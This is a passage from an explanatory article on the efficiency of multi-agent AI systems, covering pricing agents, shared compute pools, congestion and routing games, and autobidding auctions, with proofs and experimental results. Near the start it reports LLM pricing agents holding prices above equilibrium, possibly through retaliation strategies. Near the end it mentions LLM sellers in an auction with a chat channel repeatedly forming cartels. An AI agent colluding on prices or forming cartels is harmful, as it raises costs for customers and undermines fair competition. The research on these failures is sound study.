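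The main results of Fish and colleagues also come from a model now three years old. More capable models might recognize and avoid a bad equilibrium, or might be better at cooperating. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, prices were again above the equilibrium.

The hardest question is whether high prices reflect a strategy or a mistake. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law. Sellers can also end up with high prices without any threat of punishment because they misjudge their own demand, as in the experiments of Baek and colleagues. In the GPT-4 experiment, the agents responded to each other's price cuts, and introducing concerns about a price war made them charge more. Both findings point towards strategy, but an agent that copies its rival's last price would produce a similar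 pattern of responses. In either case, a price cut soon stops being profitable because the rival cuts its price too.

The remedy depends on why prices are high. If the agents misjudge demand, independent price experiments should lower prices, and the sellers might even want the better estimates. If the agents keep prices high because they expect retaliation, better estimates will not help. Hiding rivals' prices might help, as it did in the experiments of Bichler and colleagues, but customers also need to see prices to compare them.

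## Shared compute and other common capacity

AI agents that run jobs on one cluster, call the same rate-limited service or send data over one link compete for capacity instead of customers. Whatever one agent takes is unavailable to all the others, so diagonal dominance fails with as few as two agents. Some of these games lose almost all of the achievable welfare at equilibrium. Others have a good efficiency guarantee, but it has to be proved without diagonal dominance.

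### How much a common pool loses

In the common-pool game with N agents, agent i draws xᵢ and receives xᵢ(b − total use). On a computing cluster, b − total use could be the value of an hour of machine time, which falls as the cluster fills up and jobs take longer. At the unique equilibrium, each agent takes b/(N + 1). Total use is then Nb/(N + 1), each unit is worth b/(N + 1), and the agents together earn

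Nb² ÷ (N + 1)².

The planner only has to choose total use X, because the total payoff is X(b − X). This is largest at X = b/2, where it equals b²/4. The efficiency ratio is therefore

4N ÷ (N + 1)².

| Agents | Row ratio | Total use at equilibrium | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.67b | 0.89 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.80b | 0.64 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.91b | 0.33 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99b | 0.04 |

With a hundred agents, a unit is worth only 1% of what it would be worth in an empty pool. An agent that took one more unit would gain nothing, but it would reduce the value of every unit the others hold by 1. The others hold 0.98b units, so they would lose 0.98b in total, and the agent's local objective includes none of that loss.

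Cross-effects in the pool do not shrink as agents join. If one agent takes a unit, the value of every other agent's units still falls by 1. Among rival sellers, by contrast, the customers who leave one seller are divided among the others, so the effect on each rival shrinks as more sellers join.

Buying more hardware doesn't improve the ratio either. With c times the capacity, a unit is worth b − (total use)/c. This divides every own-effect and cross-effect by c, so the row ratio is still N − 1. The agents use and earn c times as much, but waste the same fraction of what they could have earned.

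Diagonal dominance can return if each agent runs out of useful work. Suppose agent i also bears a private cost of γxᵢ² because its later jobs matter less than its first ones. The size of its own-effect grows to 1 + γ, and the row ratio falls to (N − 1)/(1 + γ). For ten agents with γ = 9, the row ratio is 0.9 and the efficiency ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.90. A cluster may therefore need little coordination if its users have short queues of valuable jobs, but a lot if they can always find something else to run.

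The loss can be larger when agents differ. If one agent has b = 10 and another has b = 8, they take 4 and 2 units at equilibrium and earn 16 and 4, for a total of 20. A planner would let only the first agent use the pool, for a total of 25, so the ratio is 0.8, compared with 0.89 for two identical agents.

### Paying for a share

The agents in the pool pay nothing for the crowding they cause. In 1997, Frank Kelly proposed a mechanism for communication networks in which each agent submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the capacity equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. The joint objective is the total value that the agents get from their shares. Payments don't count toward it, because the operator gains whatever the agents pay.

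In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) prove that the efficiency ratio of this mechanism is at least 3/4 for any number of agents if each agent's value Uᵢ(d) for a share d is smooth, concave, increasing and never negative.

To see where the loss comes from, let P be the sum of the bids. If agent i has a share dᵢ and raises its bid slightly, its share grows at a rate of (1 − dᵢ)/P. It stops raising its bid when the extra value equals the extra payment, so at equilibrium

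Uᵢ′(dᵢ) × (1 − dᵢ) = P

for every agent with a positive share. A planner would equalise the marginal values Uᵢ′(dᵢ) themselves. The factor 1 − dᵢ is there because a higher bid also raises the price of the capacity the agent already has. This matters most to agents with large shares, so they hold back and end up with too little. Kelly had shown that agents who ignore their effect on the price reach the optimum.

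The bound comes from finding the worst possible case, in three steps.

1. Straight-line values are the worst. Replace each agent's value curve with a line through the origin that has the same slope at the equilibrium share. The equilibrium stays where it is, because it depends only on those slopes, and Johari and Tsitsiklis show that the efficiency ratio cannot rise.

2. Let agent 1 have the steepest line and value the whole capacity at 1. The planner gives it everything, for a total of 1. Every other agent values the whole capacity at some αᵢ ≤ 1, and the equilibrium condition becomes αᵢ(1 − dᵢ) = 1 − d₁.

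3. For a given d₁, the equilibrium total is lowest when very many small agents split the rest. An agent with a noticeable share is holding back, so it can only have won that share if it values capacity more highly. Tiny agents barely hold back, and their αᵢ is close to 1 − d₁. Total value is then d₁ + (1 − d₁)², which is smallest at d₁ = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

Ordinary numbers can bring the efficiency ratio close to the limit. Suppose agent 1 faces ten small agents that each value the whole capacity at 0.526. Agent 1 bids 0.25 and wins half, each small agent bids 0.025 and wins 5%, and the efficiency ratio is 0.763. With only two agents, the ratio cannot fall below 0.83.

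This proof does not use diagonal dominance. For N identical agents with linear values, the row ratio of the marginal-payoff matrix is (N − 2)/2, so dominance fails with four or more agents. Yet the equilibrium is unique, and the agents split the capacity equally, which is also the planner's choice. With 100 agents, the efficiency ratio is 1, compared with 0.04 in the pool.

Part of this improvement arises because capacity in Kelly's game is fixed and the agents always use all of it, so total use cannot be too high. But the guarantee does not depend heavily on this. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) shows that the loss is still at most about 34% when capacity can grow at a cost.

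The choice of joint objective matters more, because a hundred identical agents with linear values pay the operator 99% of the value they receive. If one company owns both the operator and the agents, these payments are only bookkeeping. Otherwise, the agents keep almost as little as in the free pool. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, language-model agents learned to lower their bids, which let them keep more of this money. When the agents were identical, the lower bids did not improve the use of capacity.

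AI jobs usually need several resources at once, such as processors, memory and bandwidth. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the 3/4 bound still holds if agents bid separately for each resource, as long as value is a concave function of the whole bundle. An equilibrium may not exist without a small change to the rules. Suppose every job needs equal amounts of processing and memory, and the cluster has more memory than processing. Some agent always has more memory than it can use and can save money by bidding less for it. But if all memory bids fall to zero, nobody receives any memory. The rule change lets an agent request a resource for free when nobody else is paying for it.

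### Choosing between servers

An agent often has to choose where to run a job rather than how much capacity to take. The whole job goes to one server or another, so the agent can't adjust its action slightly. Its payoff therefore has no slope in that action, and there are no own-effects and cross-effects to compare.

Allowing agents to randomise does not help. Take the earlier game in which two agents choose between identical machines and each pays the number of agents on its own machine. Let pᵢ be the probability that agent i picks the first one. Agent 1's expected cost is

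1 + p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The slope of agent 1's expected cost in p₁ is 2p₂ − 1, which depends only on the other agent's probability. The marginal-payoff matrix therefore has zeros on its diagonal. The same is true in every game of discrete choices, because an expected cost is always linear in an agent's own probabilities. Diagonal dominance can then hold only if the agents do not affect each other's choices at all. The equilibrium in this game is also not unique. There are two equilibria in which the agents use different machines, and a third in which each agent tosses a coin to choose.

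A smoothness argument avoids derivatives. (The name is misleading, since the payoffs may jump.) Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost in outcome s, and C(s) the total cost. Roughgarden calls a game smooth if there are numbers A > 0 and B < 1 such that, for every two outcomes s and s*,

sum of Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ A × C(s*) + B × C(s).

The left-hand side is the sum of the costs each agent would incur if it alone switched from s to its action in s*. Let s be an equilibrium and s* the joint optimum. No agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most this sum. Hence C(s) ≤ A × C(s*) + B × C(s), and the efficiency ratio is at least (1 − B)/A.

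The floor of 0.4 for congestion games with costs of ax + b for x users, where a and b are not negative, follows from an inequality for whole numbers. Suppose z agents use a resource in outcome s and y agents use it in s*. An agent that switches to the resource alone finds at most z + 1 users there, itself included. The y agents that would switch to it therefore contribute at most ay(z + 1) + by to the left-hand side. For all non-negative whole numbers,

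y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Summing over all resources gives A = 5/3 and B = 1/3, so total cost at equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the optimum, which corresponds to the floor of 0.4. The proof relies on the number of agents being whole, because the inequality fails for some fractional values, such as y = 1 and z = 1.5.

Three agents are enough to reach 0.4. Each agent has its own g-server and h-server, and the cost of using a server is the number of agents on it. An agent can run its job on its own two servers or on three that belong to others: the next agent's g-server and both of the other agents' h-servers. If all three agents use their own servers, each has a cost of 2. If they all use the others' servers, each has a cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. An agent that switched back alone would share its g-server with one other agent and its h-server with two, so its cost would still be 2 + 3 = 5,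 and it has no reason to switch.

This equilibrium is fragile. If one agent returns to its own pair, each of the other two can save 2 by doing the same. Because of such instability, Piliouras and colleagues expect learning agents to avoid the worst equilibria.

The 0.4 bound holds for any number of agents in a congestion game because each has a fixed task and decides only where to do it. In the common pool, the ratio falls to zero as the number of agents grows because they can expand their use until another unit is worth almost nothing. Autonomous agents that can start new jobs whenever capacity seems plentiful resemble the agents in the pool.

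The requirement that costs rise linearly with load is also restrictive, because servers near full load tend to slow down much faster than that. Johari and Tsitsiklis note that traffic routing can be arbitrarily inefficient when delays are nonlinear.

If each agent needs only one server, straight-line costs give a better bound of 3/4 for equilibria without randomisation. No smoothness argument can prove this bound, because a smoothness bound also covers agents that randomise, and the coin toss above has a ratio of only 2/3.

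This wider coverage is the main advantage of smoothness arguments. Roughgarden shows that the bound of 0.4 applies to the average cost over many rounds if each agent's regret per round shrinks to zero, even if the agents' choices never converge and are correlated. The bound also weakens gradually for approximate equilibria. If no agent's cost is more than 1 + ε times what it could achieve by switching alone, with ε below 2, total cost is at most 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) times the optimum. For ε = 0.1, the guaranteed efficiency ratio is about 0.35.

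### Fifty agents and two roads

Language-model agents can fail to meet even these generous conditions. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. A road with n of the N agents takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so this is a congestion game in which travel time grows linearly with load. The same model could describe two identical servers. When the agents split equally, each trip takes 60 minutes, and this split is both an equilibrium and the optimum.

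Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. It saw its own choices and travel times from the last five rounds, and its prompt asked it to consider how others might react to the same information. The researchers varied only the message that all agents received before each round, with ten runs of 60 rounds per message:

| Message to all agents | Mean travel time (minutes) | Efficiency ratio |
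|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 0.63 |
| Both roads' times in the last round | 71 | 0.85 |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 | 0.94 |
| Which road was less crowded, with a warning that others may switch to it | 95 | 0.63 |
| Independent coin tosses, for comparison | 60.8 | 0.99 |

With no message, the agents switched roads in large groups. In one run, all 29 agents on the slower road switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed. That left 48 agents on one road and 2 on the other, and from then on almost every agent changed roads in every round.

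The warning produced a different failure, in which about 96% of the agents used the same road and stayed there, apparently because each expected the others to rush to the emptier one. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes and could cut this to 26.4 by switching. Only about 7% of agents changed roads in a typical round. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to round 100, and the crowding persisted in every run.

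This outcome is not an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy does not apply to it. The bound for approximate equilibria doesn't apply either, because it requires ε to be below 2. Here ε is about 2.6, since the agents on the crowded road face 3.6 times the delay they could have by switching. But the efficiency ratio of 0.63 is well above the floor of 0.4, and it would be 0.6 even if all agents took the same road. An engineer who checked only whether the system met the classical guarantee would find nothing wrong.

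The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents avoid the less crowded road, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes, and neither model got stuck. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini took 70 to 75 minutes after the warning. Reasoning does not solve the problem in every model, though. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck in all ten runs, including the five without the warning. It took about 92 minutes when told only which road was less crowded.

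This game has only two roads and immediate feedback, and the prompt's instruction to think about others' reactions may itself have encouraged the avoidance. How the prompt presents the game's history also matters. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) varied this presentation in a repeated routing game. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium when agents saw a summary instead of a full transcript, their regret instead of their payoffs, and less about what the others had done. Bichler and colleagues found much the same for pricing agents. Playing closer to equilibrium reduced the sellers' profits in that setting, but it would save everyone time on two identical roads.

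### Copies of one model

The travel times in this experiment follow from a simple formula. If f is the fraction of agents that choose the previously less crowded road, then

mean travel time = 60 + 160 × [(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f].

The first term measures a lasting bias towards one choice, and the second measures swings from round to round. After the warning, f averaged 0.04, and almost all the lost time came from the bias.

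Suppose there is no bias, so that each agent picks either road half the time, but any two agents' choices have a correlation of r. The variance of f is then ¼ × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)r], and the time lost is

40 × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)r] minutes.

The loss is 0.8 minutes for 50 independent agents, but a correlation of 0.1 between them raises it to 4.7 minutes. With 5,000 agents, the loss nearly disappears if they are independent but is still 4 minutes if they are correlated. Adding more copies of a model therefore does not average out the tendencies they share.

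The correlation comes from the agents' common training and the message they all read, not from their effects on one another, so the interaction matrix does not capture this risk. Two populations can play the same game, with the same payoffs and cross-effects, and perform very differently because only one consists of copies.

People playing the same game varied more than the agents did. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants for twelve groups of 20, and gave six groups the travel times and the other six the tip with the warning. Both sets of groups averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if they had chosen roads by tossing coins. Groups of 20 GPT agents took 73 and 96 minutes with the same messages. Some people consistently took the less crowded road and others consistently avoided it, so on average about half chose it. After the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents chose the less crowded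 road in fewer than a tenth of the rounds. The comparison is not exact, because the people were paid according to their travel times and played on different dates from the agents.

Giving copies different information can partly make up for their lack of variety. When 5 of 20 agents received the warning and the rest received the travel times, the average was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no agents received the warning, 80 when 15 did, and 95 when all did.

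In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With 5 people and 15 agents, all given the warning, the group averaged 71 minutes, much less than agents alone. But the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If the agents had been acting for clients, the clients would have been better off choosing for themselves.

### Competing for too few places

In the road game, every agent eventually gets through. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied a harsher case in which three or four agents share one or two places. In each round, every agent decides whether to request a place, and the system overloads if requests outnumber places. Across 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, groups of larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%, though other settings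 also differed between the runs. If each agent had requested a place at random, with probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, the rate would have been 26% to 31%.

Mori and Johnson argue that agents with similar reasoning draw the same conclusion from the same history and act together, so unpredictability protects the system.

The scoring rule is probably responsible for much of the overload too. An agent scores +1 if it requests a place and there is no overload, or if it stays out and there is one. Otherwise it scores −1. With three agents and one place, if the other two each request it with probability 1/3, an agent scores +1 far more often by requesting than by staying out, so the random baseline is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium where all three use the same probability, each requests the place half the time, and the system is overloaded in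 50% of rounds. With four agents and two places, the figure is 57%. The smaller models therefore did about as badly as one would expect from self-interested agents, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

The agents as a group also had little reason to prevent overload. With three agents and one place, their total score is −1 whether one or two of them request the place. The researchers judged the agents by an objective that the agents' own scores hardly reflected.

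In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used the same scoring rule with seven very small models of 124 to 410 million parameters, which might run on a device without an internet connection. The number of places ranged from one to six. Each model read the recent numbers of requests and predicted the next one. A program used this forecast to calculate the probability that there would be room. An adjustable setting determined how far the agent followed the forecast or did the opposite, and the agent then requested a place or held back at random. Each version with different models ran 20 times for 500 rounds.

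When there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, independent random requests caused the least overload, and identical models that adjusted their settings by trial and error caused the most. With four or more places, a mix of different models that learned in this way did best and almost eliminated overload. Johnson attributes this change to the size of the blocs that form. In the version where agents could also sense and join groups, they usually split into three that followed the forecast, three that opposed it and one on its own. A bloc of three overloads a system with two places but fits within one with four.

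The title is stronger than this experiment can support. The random agents requested places with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, so their designer had given them information that the other agents lacked. External code, not the models, formed the groups. The experiment does show that the outcome depends heavily on whether a bloc of agents that act alike fits within the capacity.

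The number of overloads also doesn't show how severe they are. Suppose seven agents share two places. If each agent independently requests a place with probability 2/7 in each round, they overload the system in 32% of rounds. If they all request places together with the same probability, they overload it in only 29% of rounds, but every overload involves all seven agents, and both places are unused in the other rounds.

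### Hundreds of agents

The common-pool formula predicts that large groups do much worse than small ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested group sizes from 4 to 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. To make this practical, they had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, and the programs played the games. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game when told to favour the group, and another 512 when told to favour themselves.

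In one of the three games, the agents harvest a common stock that carries over between rounds and regrows. Each agent takes either a restrained or a double share. The stock never declines if everyone is restrained, but it is permanently depleted if everyone takes a double share in the first round. Willis and colleagues measure welfare on a scale from 0, the worst possible total over 20 rounds, to 1, the best.

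With four agents, Gemini's strategies did well in any mixture of selfish and group-minded instructions. With 64, they reached only about 0.5 even when every agent was told to favour the group, which a developer testing only groups of four would have missed. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies preserved the stock at every group size, but large groups did worse as more agents used these models' selfish strategies.

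The researchers then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and instructions of users with higher payoffs. After 2,000 rounds of copying, average welfare was:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common pool that regrows | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Contributions to a public good | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Contributions to avert a disaster, with a threshold | 0.57 | 0.23 |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some consist by chance entirely of group-minded agents, whose high payoffs encourage others to copy them. An agent in a small group also has less reason to overuse the pool, because it bears more of the resulting loss. If it takes a double share, it bears roughly a quarter of the later loss in a group of four, but only about one sixty-fourth in a group of 64.

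These numbers are not forecasts, because the agents had only two actions and could not communicate, the models wrote their strategies with little reasoning, and real users do not switch assistants based on payoffs alone. The results also depended on how strongly users favoured successful setups, although larger groups remained at greater risk.

### Evidence from real systems

Willis and colleagues also mention a real case in which crawlers collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. This looks like a common pool because access was free and each crawler's operator had a reason to download as much as possible before other crawlers slowed the site. Their other example, many AI assistants sharing a rate-limited service, is hypothetical.

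The crawler case shows that automated systems can exhaust a shared resource without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because much of the harm fell on the sites' owners and human visitors, and a joint objective based on the crawlers' own payoffs would not count that harm. We also can't tell from the outages how much each crawler slowed the others, and without those cross-effects we can't say how much the crawlers would have gained by coordinating.

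## Agents that bid for ad slots and tasks

An agent that wants an advertising slot, or the right to answer a user's question, usually has to outbid other agents for it. The winner gets the whole item, so a small change in a bid usually has no effect on who wins, but occasionally it moves the whole item from one agent to another. Diagonal dominance therefore can't be applied to such a game.

Suppose an item is worth 10 to agent A and 6 to agent B in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If B bids 5, A's profit is zero for any bid below 5 and almost 5 for a bid just above it. Each further unit that A bids reduces its profit by one. A's marginal payoff is therefore 0 when it loses and −1 when it wins, and a small change in either bid does not alter it. Except where the two bids are equal and the slopes don't exist, every entry of the marginal-payoff matrix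 is zero, including the diagonal, so the effect of an agent's own bid on its marginal payoff can't outweigh the effect of the other agent's bid.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent that maximises profit cannot do better than bid its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If every agent does this, the item goes to the one that values it most. But there are other equilibria. If the item is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, B might bid 20 and A nothing. B then wins for free, and A would have to pay 20 to beat it, so neither gains by changing its bid. The efficiency ratio is 0.1. Theorems about auctions often exclude such cases by assuming that no agent bids more than its value. That assumption is reasonable for agents that maximise profit, but many automated advertising agents have good reason to bid more.

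### First-price auctions

The joint objective in this section is welfare, the total value of the items to the agents that win them. Payments don't count toward welfare, as in Kelly's mechanism for sharing capacity.

Agents in a first-price auction bid below their value, since they would otherwise make no profit. Welfare falls when the agent with the highest value bids so far below it that it loses. Suppose the item is always worth 1 to A, while its value to B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only B knows it. A should always win, but at equilibrium it chooses a random bid between 0.5 and 0.75. It expects to earn 0.25 from any bid in that range, since a bid of 0.75 always wins and a bid of 0.5 wins half the time. B bids 1 − 1/(4v) when its value v is above 0.5. B wins a quarter of all auctions, and the efficiency ratio is 0.963.

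A smoothness argument limits this loss in general. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) starts with a simple version. Let v be the highest value and p the winning bid at equilibrium. Suppose the agent with value v had bid v/2 instead. If this bid wins, the agent's profit is v/2. If it loses, the profit is zero, but some other bid was at least v/2, so p is too. Either way, the profit is at least v/2 − p. Agents can't gain by deviating at equilibrium, so their total equilibrium profit is at least v/2 − p on average. Adding the payment p gives welfare of at least v/2, or half the optimum.

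A random deviation gives a better bound. Let the agent draw a bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with probability density 1/(v − x). Higher bids leave less profit but are more likely, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the expected profit against a highest rival bid of p is at least

(1 − 1/e)v − p.

The efficiency ratio is therefore at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. This bound is the best possible if the agents' values can be correlated. If their values are independent, *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (2022) proves that the best possible bound is 1 − 1/e², or about 0.865. Earlier work had only placed it between 0.743 and 0.869.

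Even if every agent knows the others' values, the ratio can fall to 0.632 when agents bid on many items at once, as *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) shows. This result applies when winning more items never increases what another item is worth to an agent.

### AI agents that bid for prompts

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* applies these results to a market where AI agents bid for each user prompt. The winner pays its bid, answers the prompt and receives a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus the cost of answering.

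The paper argues that such markets often have a competitive floor, which means that several agents would do the job reasonably well. In the simplest case, at least two agents always value the prompt at α times the expected highest value or more. The winning bid can't then be much below this level, because the losing agent would raise its own bid. Welfare is therefore at least α of the optimum, and the usual argument secures 1 − 1/e of whatever lies above it:

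efficiency ratio ≥ α + (1 − 1/e)(1 − α) = (1 − 1/e) + α/e.

If a rival always values the prompt at half the expected top value or more, the guarantee rises from 63% to 82%.

Competition strengthens the guarantee for bidding agents, unlike for pricing agents, whose guarantee weakens as their products become closer substitutes. Competition reduces sellers' revenue, but among bidders it raises payments, which don't count toward welfare. If two agents are almost equally good at a task, little welfare is lost when the worse one wins.

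Real markets will have some prompts that only one agent can handle. The paper extends the bound to floors that hold on most prompts, but the guarantee then depends heavily on the number of competitors. Suppose that on 90% of prompts, a certain number of agents reach 90% of the average top value. The guarantee is about 63% with two such agents, 74% with four and 84% with sixteen.

The researchers also simulated auctions using 110 of the 112 language models in EmbedLLM, a dataset of more than 30,000 prompts and the models' scored answers. They estimated each model's chance of answering a prompt correctly from its results on the 16 most similar prompts, and subtracted a cost proportional to the model's size. They then sorted the prompts into 20 clusters and computed approximate equilibria for each. In an "adversarial" version, they picked the bidder's response that was worst for welfare among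 those that earned it at least 95% of its best possible profit.

| Who answers each prompt | Efficiency ratio, all prompts | Efficiency ratio, worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A random model | 0.542 | 0.083 |
| The best single model | 0.781 | 0.060 |
| The best model for each cluster | 0.894 | 0.640 |
| Auction winner, typical equilibrium | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Auction winner, adversarial equilibrium | 0.988 | 0.930 |

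For this market, the competitive-floor bound guarantees 0.799, which is well below the simulated results but much better than 0.632.

The comparison with the other rules overstates the auction's advantage, because bidders in the simulation have an estimated value for every prompt, while the rule in the third row uses only the cluster. The estimates come from past scores on similar prompts, which a central router could look up just as easily. A router with the same estimates would reach a ratio of 1 by definition. The auction would have a real advantage in markets where agents have information about themselves that the platform cannot measure.

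In smaller markets, competition affected the welfare loss. The researchers compared four-model groups that had nearly the same optimal welfare. A group with one strong general-purpose model and three weak specialists lost 5.1% of welfare at the adversarial equilibrium, while a group with two general-purpose and two weaker models lost 0.8%.

A platform can create a competitive floor by entering its own model and always bidding that model's true value. If this value averages half of the top value, even if it is lower on some prompts, the guarantee is again 82%. The platform could also exclude weak models before the auction, but this might remove the best model for a particular prompt.

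In these simulations, an algorithm computed the bidders' strategies; language models didn't decide what to bid. The bounds also assume that agents know their own expected quality and don't coordinate. Language models that sold goods in an auction with a chat channel repeatedly formed cartels, so it isn't safe to assume that agents won't coordinate.

### Agents that buy as much value as their targets allow

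Advertisers now rarely choose bids for individual auctions. Instead, they give an automated bidding agent a goal, such as maximizing sales, and limits on its spending. Two common limits are a budget and a return-on-spend target, which requires the total value of what the agent wins to be at least a certain multiple of its total payments. We can choose units that make this multiple 1, so the agent's total payments must not exceed the total value of the items it wins.

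Such an agent does not maximise profit, and it will overpay for one item if it has saved enough on another. Consider a second-price auction for each of two ad slots:

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slot 2 | 0.01 | 1 |

The best allocation gives slot 1 to A and slot 2 to B, for welfare of 2. Each agent bids its values times a constant. If A's constant is 200 and B's is 1, A bids 200 for slot 1 and 2 for slot 2, while B bids 0 and 1. A wins slot 1 for 0 and slot 2 for 1. Its total payment of 1 is within its total value of 1.01, and it already has both slots. B would have to pay 2 for slot 2, which is worth only 1 to it, and this would break its target. Neither agent can do better, so this is an equilibrium, with an efficiency ratio of 1.01 ÷ 2, or 0.505. As A's value for slot 2 approaches 0, the ratio approaches 1/2.

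In another, efficient equilibrium, both agents use a multiplier of 2, and B bids 2 for slot 2 and gets it for 0.02. A cannot take the slot, because a payment of 2 would exceed the value of everything A could win. The equilibrium the agents reach can depend on which one starts out bidding more aggressively.

*Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) proves that the price of anarchy is at least 1/2. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022) summarises the argument, which divides the items into two groups.

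1. Some items go to the same agent as in the optimum, so no value is lost on them.

2. The others go to the wrong agent. The right agent bids at least its value for each of these, because bidding its value can never break its target. The winner therefore pays at least that value.

Total payments are thus at least the value that the second group contributes to the optimum. No agent pays more than the value it wins, so total payments are at most equilibrium welfare. Equilibrium welfare is therefore at least as large as each group's contribution to the optimum, so the optimum is at most twice equilibrium welfare.

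The proof also works with budgets if we measure liquid welfare, which counts each agent's value only up to the amount it could pay. Aggarwal and co-authors allow each agent any number of such limits.

Advertisers may also choose their limits strategically. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows that equilibrium liquid welfare is at least half the optimum if advertisers can choose their budgets and none of them randomises. If they can set only a value per click or a return target, liquid welfare can fall to a fraction of the optimum proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of advertisers.

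First-price auctions don't remove the problem. If each agent had to bid the same multiple of its value for every slot, it would pay that multiple of the value it won, so the multiple could not exceed 1. All agents would then bid their values, and the ratio would be 1. But A can do better by bidding almost nothing for slot 1 and slightly more than 1 for slot 2, which recreates the waste. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) proves that the floor is exactly 1/2 when agents can choose such bids freely. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a 2024 survey by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, gives a slightly lower floor of 0.457 for markets that mix these agents with agents that maximise profit.

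Ad pages often have several slots, and the bound then depends on both the payment rule and the definition of equilibrium. The survey reports no positive floor for the generalised second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid, if we require only that no agent would gain by bidding its values. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) proves a tight floor of 1/2 in sponsored shopping for autobidding equilibria, which place stricter conditions on the agents' bids.

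### Raising the floor

Choosing the winner partly at random raises the worst-case ratio slightly, from 0.5 to 0.527 in an auction that Mehta designed for two agents. The higher bidder wins for certain only if its bid is at least 1.703 times the other. Otherwise it wins with probability 0.6. In the example, A would have to pay about 1.12 to be sure of winning slot 2 when B bids 1, which it cannot afford. A randomised first-price auction does slightly better, with a ratio of about 0.56.

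These gains disappear in large markets. Mehta proves that, as the number of bidders per item grows, no truthful auction that treats all bidders alike can guarantee more than 1/2 from the bids alone. (An auction is truthful if an agent that maximises profit does best by bidding its value.)

Knowing the agents' values helps much more. Suppose the platform's machine-learning model estimates each value at between γ times the true value and the true value. With γ = 0.8, the platform could refuse to sell slot 1 to A for less than 0.8. Slot 2 costs 1, and A would have at most 0.21 left, so it could no longer take slot 2 from B.

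The survey gives these floors for truthful auctions:

| Use of the estimates | Guaranteed efficiency ratio | With γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Minimum prices, or bonuses added to bids | 1/(2 − γ) | 0.833 |
| Both | (1 + γ)/2 | 0.9 |

Minimum prices are risky if an estimated value is too high. At a minimum of 1.2, A could not buy slot 1 within its target, and the slot would go unsold. *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (2021) notes that the platform can lower all minimum prices to be safe, but it has to know how large its errors can be. The platform also needs access to the values, which it may not have if a third party runs the bidding software.

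Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that guiding agents to a good equilibrium can be extremely hard for the platform. Deciding whether a second-price market has any equilibrium with a ratio above 0.51 is NP-hard, so no fast method works for every market unless P = NP. With estimates of accuracy γ, it is also NP-hard to find an equilibrium guaranteed to have more than (1 + γ)/2 of the best equilibrium's welfare. These results concern the hardest markets, and a typical ad market could be much easier.

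The agents may not reach an equilibrium. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that two agents bidding for two items can behave chaotically if they adjust their multipliers in large enough steps. Their example was already known as a case of inefficiency under return targets. With more agents and items, chaos can occur even when the adjustments are continuous, so smaller steps do not always prevent it.

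According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, several standard algorithms guarantee at least half of the optimal liquid welfare when all agents use them, even if their bids never converge.

### Budget pacing restores the matrix

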